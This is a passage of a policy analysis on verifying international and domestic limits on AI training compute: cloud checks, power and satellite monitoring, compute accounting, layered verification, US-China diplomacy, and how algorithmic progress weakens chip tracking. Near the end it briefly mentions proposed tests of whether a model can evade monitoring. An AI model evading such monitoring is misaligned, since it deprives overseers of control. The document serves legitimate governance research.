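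Cloud companies can also use software to guess what a customer is doing from power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the data came from a computing cluster at MIT and nobody was trying to fool them. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of job would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs.

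Customers can avoid these checks by splitting a job between cloud companies or by buying their own machines. The larger gap for custom accelerators is that the checks apply only to customers. When Google trains its own model on its own TPUs, there is no customer to identify, and Meta uses its MTIA chips for its own services.

The other objection is privacy. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the verifying and how the government would keep the information safe. They recommend collecting only a few facts, such as whether a run has passed the threshold, and not the training data. Egan and Heim's count of chip-hours would fit this recommendation well.

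### Power use, satellite images and inspection

Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, so a government can look for them even if their owners don't disclose them. An agreement could then compel the owners to produce usage logs, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out. Ansari notes that utilities already meter power at each site and that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared one.

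Neither method shows what the computers are doing. Climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would produce a false alarm. Detection also depends on how much power a run uses relative to the site's capacity. Training the 2022 language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.15% of what a 100-megawatt site can draw. In a run of 10^26 operations on 17,000 Ironwoods, the chips would draw about 10 megawatts, which would be obvious at a small site but could look like ordinary demand at a large one.

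Satellite images have the same limits and do not show what is inside buildings. Even with them, Epoch AI overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by a factor of about 1.8. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) class satellite images as a supplement rather than one of their main layers of verification.

Inspection reveals the most but also places the greatest burden on the owner. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. The inspectors would need permission to enter and could visit only the sites they knew about.

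Inspectors could also apply "compute accounting" to check how a site uses its chips. The operator logs every job, a verifier confirms a sample of the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. For example, a site with 100,000 Ironwoods has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier has confirmed 40 million of them, 32 million remain unexplained, fewer than the 36 million that a run of 10^26 operations would take.

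That conclusion depends on how efficiently the chips could run. If Google's engineers could reach half of peak speed instead of a third, the run would take only 24 million chip-hours, and the site could have hidden it. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible efficiency as an open research problem. This is harder to estimate for TPUs than for GPUs, because most of the people who know how to get the best performance out of TPUs work for Google.

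Confirming the log is also harder. The verifier would rerun some of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Rerunning a TPU job exactly would probably require TPUs, which only Google can supply.

### Studies that combine the layers

Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks: checking that the owner accurately described the declared uses of AI chips, and checking that there were no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or on hidden chips. They identify six verification layers and argue that each one, if complete, could verify compliance by itself. The last column of the table covers how custom accelerators would affect each layer.

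| Layer | Assessment by Baker and colleagues | Effect of custom accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Clearest view of what a chip does, but unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges | The designer may be the company under inspection |
| Taps on the network between chips | Could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware | Direct links between TPUs bypass the network card |
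| Sensors such as power meters | Could fit existing chips, but need trusted data centres for the analysis | Each kind of chip needs its own performance model |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use, with unclear effectiveness | Little change |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and with precedents, but people may lie | Little change |
| National intelligence | May work without the other state's consent, but outsiders cannot easily verify it | Fewer companies to watch |

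Several layers are valuable because a cheater has to defeat them all. If six layers each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, together they would catch 88% of violations. Independence is harder with captive chips, because the information behind the three technical layers would come largely from one designer. If those three succeeded or failed together, the six layers would catch only as much as four independent ones, or 76%. Baker and colleagues do not give detection rates, and nobody has tested the full set.

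They conclude that the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. They think states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, though this would take substantial political will, and they say most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research.

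*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that states are more likely to agree on rules that they can reliably verify. It sorts ten verification methods by the cooperation they need. Some, such as intelligence gathering, need little or none, others need the suspected state's approval, and the rest depend on rules about advanced hardware. A register at TSMC of the chips it makes would need Taiwan's cooperation but not China's, while an inspection in Guizhou would need China's.

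Domestic rules can rely less on on-chip mechanisms than treaties can. A US regulator can demand records, question staff under oath and prosecute a company that lies, so billing data, supplier records and inspections could provide most of the oversight. Ansari's analysis shows that treaties most need on-chip metering and proof of what a chip computed, which are the least mature mechanisms. Ansari recommends that treaties aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than unbreakable hardware.

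Staff and money limit oversight at home. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that even this would not close the agency's resource gap. The paper therefore favours checks that private companies carry out alongside BIS. Such checks work reasonably well when Nvidia checks a reseller. With a captive chip, the cloud company would be checking itself, so BIS would have to pay for an outside auditor or make the company pay for one.

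### Timing and trust between states

Published estimates of how long an international system would take depend on how much effort governments make. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. With serious effort, they could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

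International nuclear oversight developed more slowly. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first US proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 to the speech that started serious talks, three more to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another for it to take effect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws the lesson from arms control that states should build an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. For custom accelerators, a register at TSMC would be an obvious early part of such a system.

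The most detailed plan for a US-Chinese agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios. Under the plan, governments would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, after one or two years of work on the verification technology (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The plan assumes that computing power nobody can track will not become a danger for about ten years.

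The remaining 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be 300,000, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than two weeks if linked together. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China by then is more than twice that amount, so China would have to declare many of those chips for the plan to reach its target.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that being able to see chips does not mean governments will agree. Friedman notes that the plan's own authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. These estimates are guesses, but they come from people who want the plan to succeed.

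Recent diplomacy supports this caution. In September 2026 US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two presidents then agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An agreement to open data centres to the other side's inspectors would be a much larger commitment.

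War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test-ban talks as a warning. The negotiators could not agree on intrusive checks, so their treaty left out underground tests, the only category that needed such checks. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it covered large declared data centres but left out anything that requires on-site inspection.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A register at TSMC would cover nearly all of American companies' chips but very few of China's own, so Washington could not offer it as an equal exchange. China would have to give access to SMIC's records in return. Researchers from both countries have begun to work on the subject together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure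 as complementary ways of checking claims, and say that all three need more research and testing.

### Algorithmic progress as a limit on chip tracking

Every form of chip tracking assumes that making a dangerous AI system takes a lot of computing power. Better algorithms weaken that assumption, whatever chip a developer uses. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于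 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

A run of that size would occupy, for three months, about 0.2% of the computing power that existed at the end of 2025. That is about 17,000 Ironwoods, which would cost Google some $200 million to buy, or 39,000 H100s. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same result would take a tenth of the computing power about two years later. A register that missed 1% of the world's chips might be good enough to prevent a secret run today but useless against one in 2029.

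Legal thresholds have the same problem. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, IT之家 reports. Since June the company has recommended 10^25. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude models needed, which suggests that regulators cannot rely on outside estimates to determine who has crossed a threshold.

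Some readers thought Anthropic's figures seriously undermined agreements that limit computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) noted that Plan A, from AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would let researchers publish their algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. That reasoning fails if much smaller clusters are enough. A critic had already argued in a discussion of *AI 2040* that limits on giant data centres would not be enough if somebody published a far more efficient algorithm. Defenders answered that the plan also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress.

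The reply is that computing power still matters a great deal. McCandlish himself calls it an important foundation of AI research and development. Researchers need chips to try out new algorithms, and a company with both the algorithm and more chips can build a stronger model. Running a finished model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents, also takes chips.

Responding to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's figure covers only most of its models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. In his example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut the requirement threefold, matching it would still take 10^26. The main question is how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

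Chip tracking can therefore still show which companies and countries could build the strongest models or run them on a large scale, but it is becoming less able to guarantee that nobody else can match last year's models.

The measures that might replace it have gaps too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149.

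Kaplan proposes capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at AI companies, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor. None of these depends on the type of chip. Auditors stationed at Google or Amazon could also check the company's chip inventory and usage logs at little extra cost.
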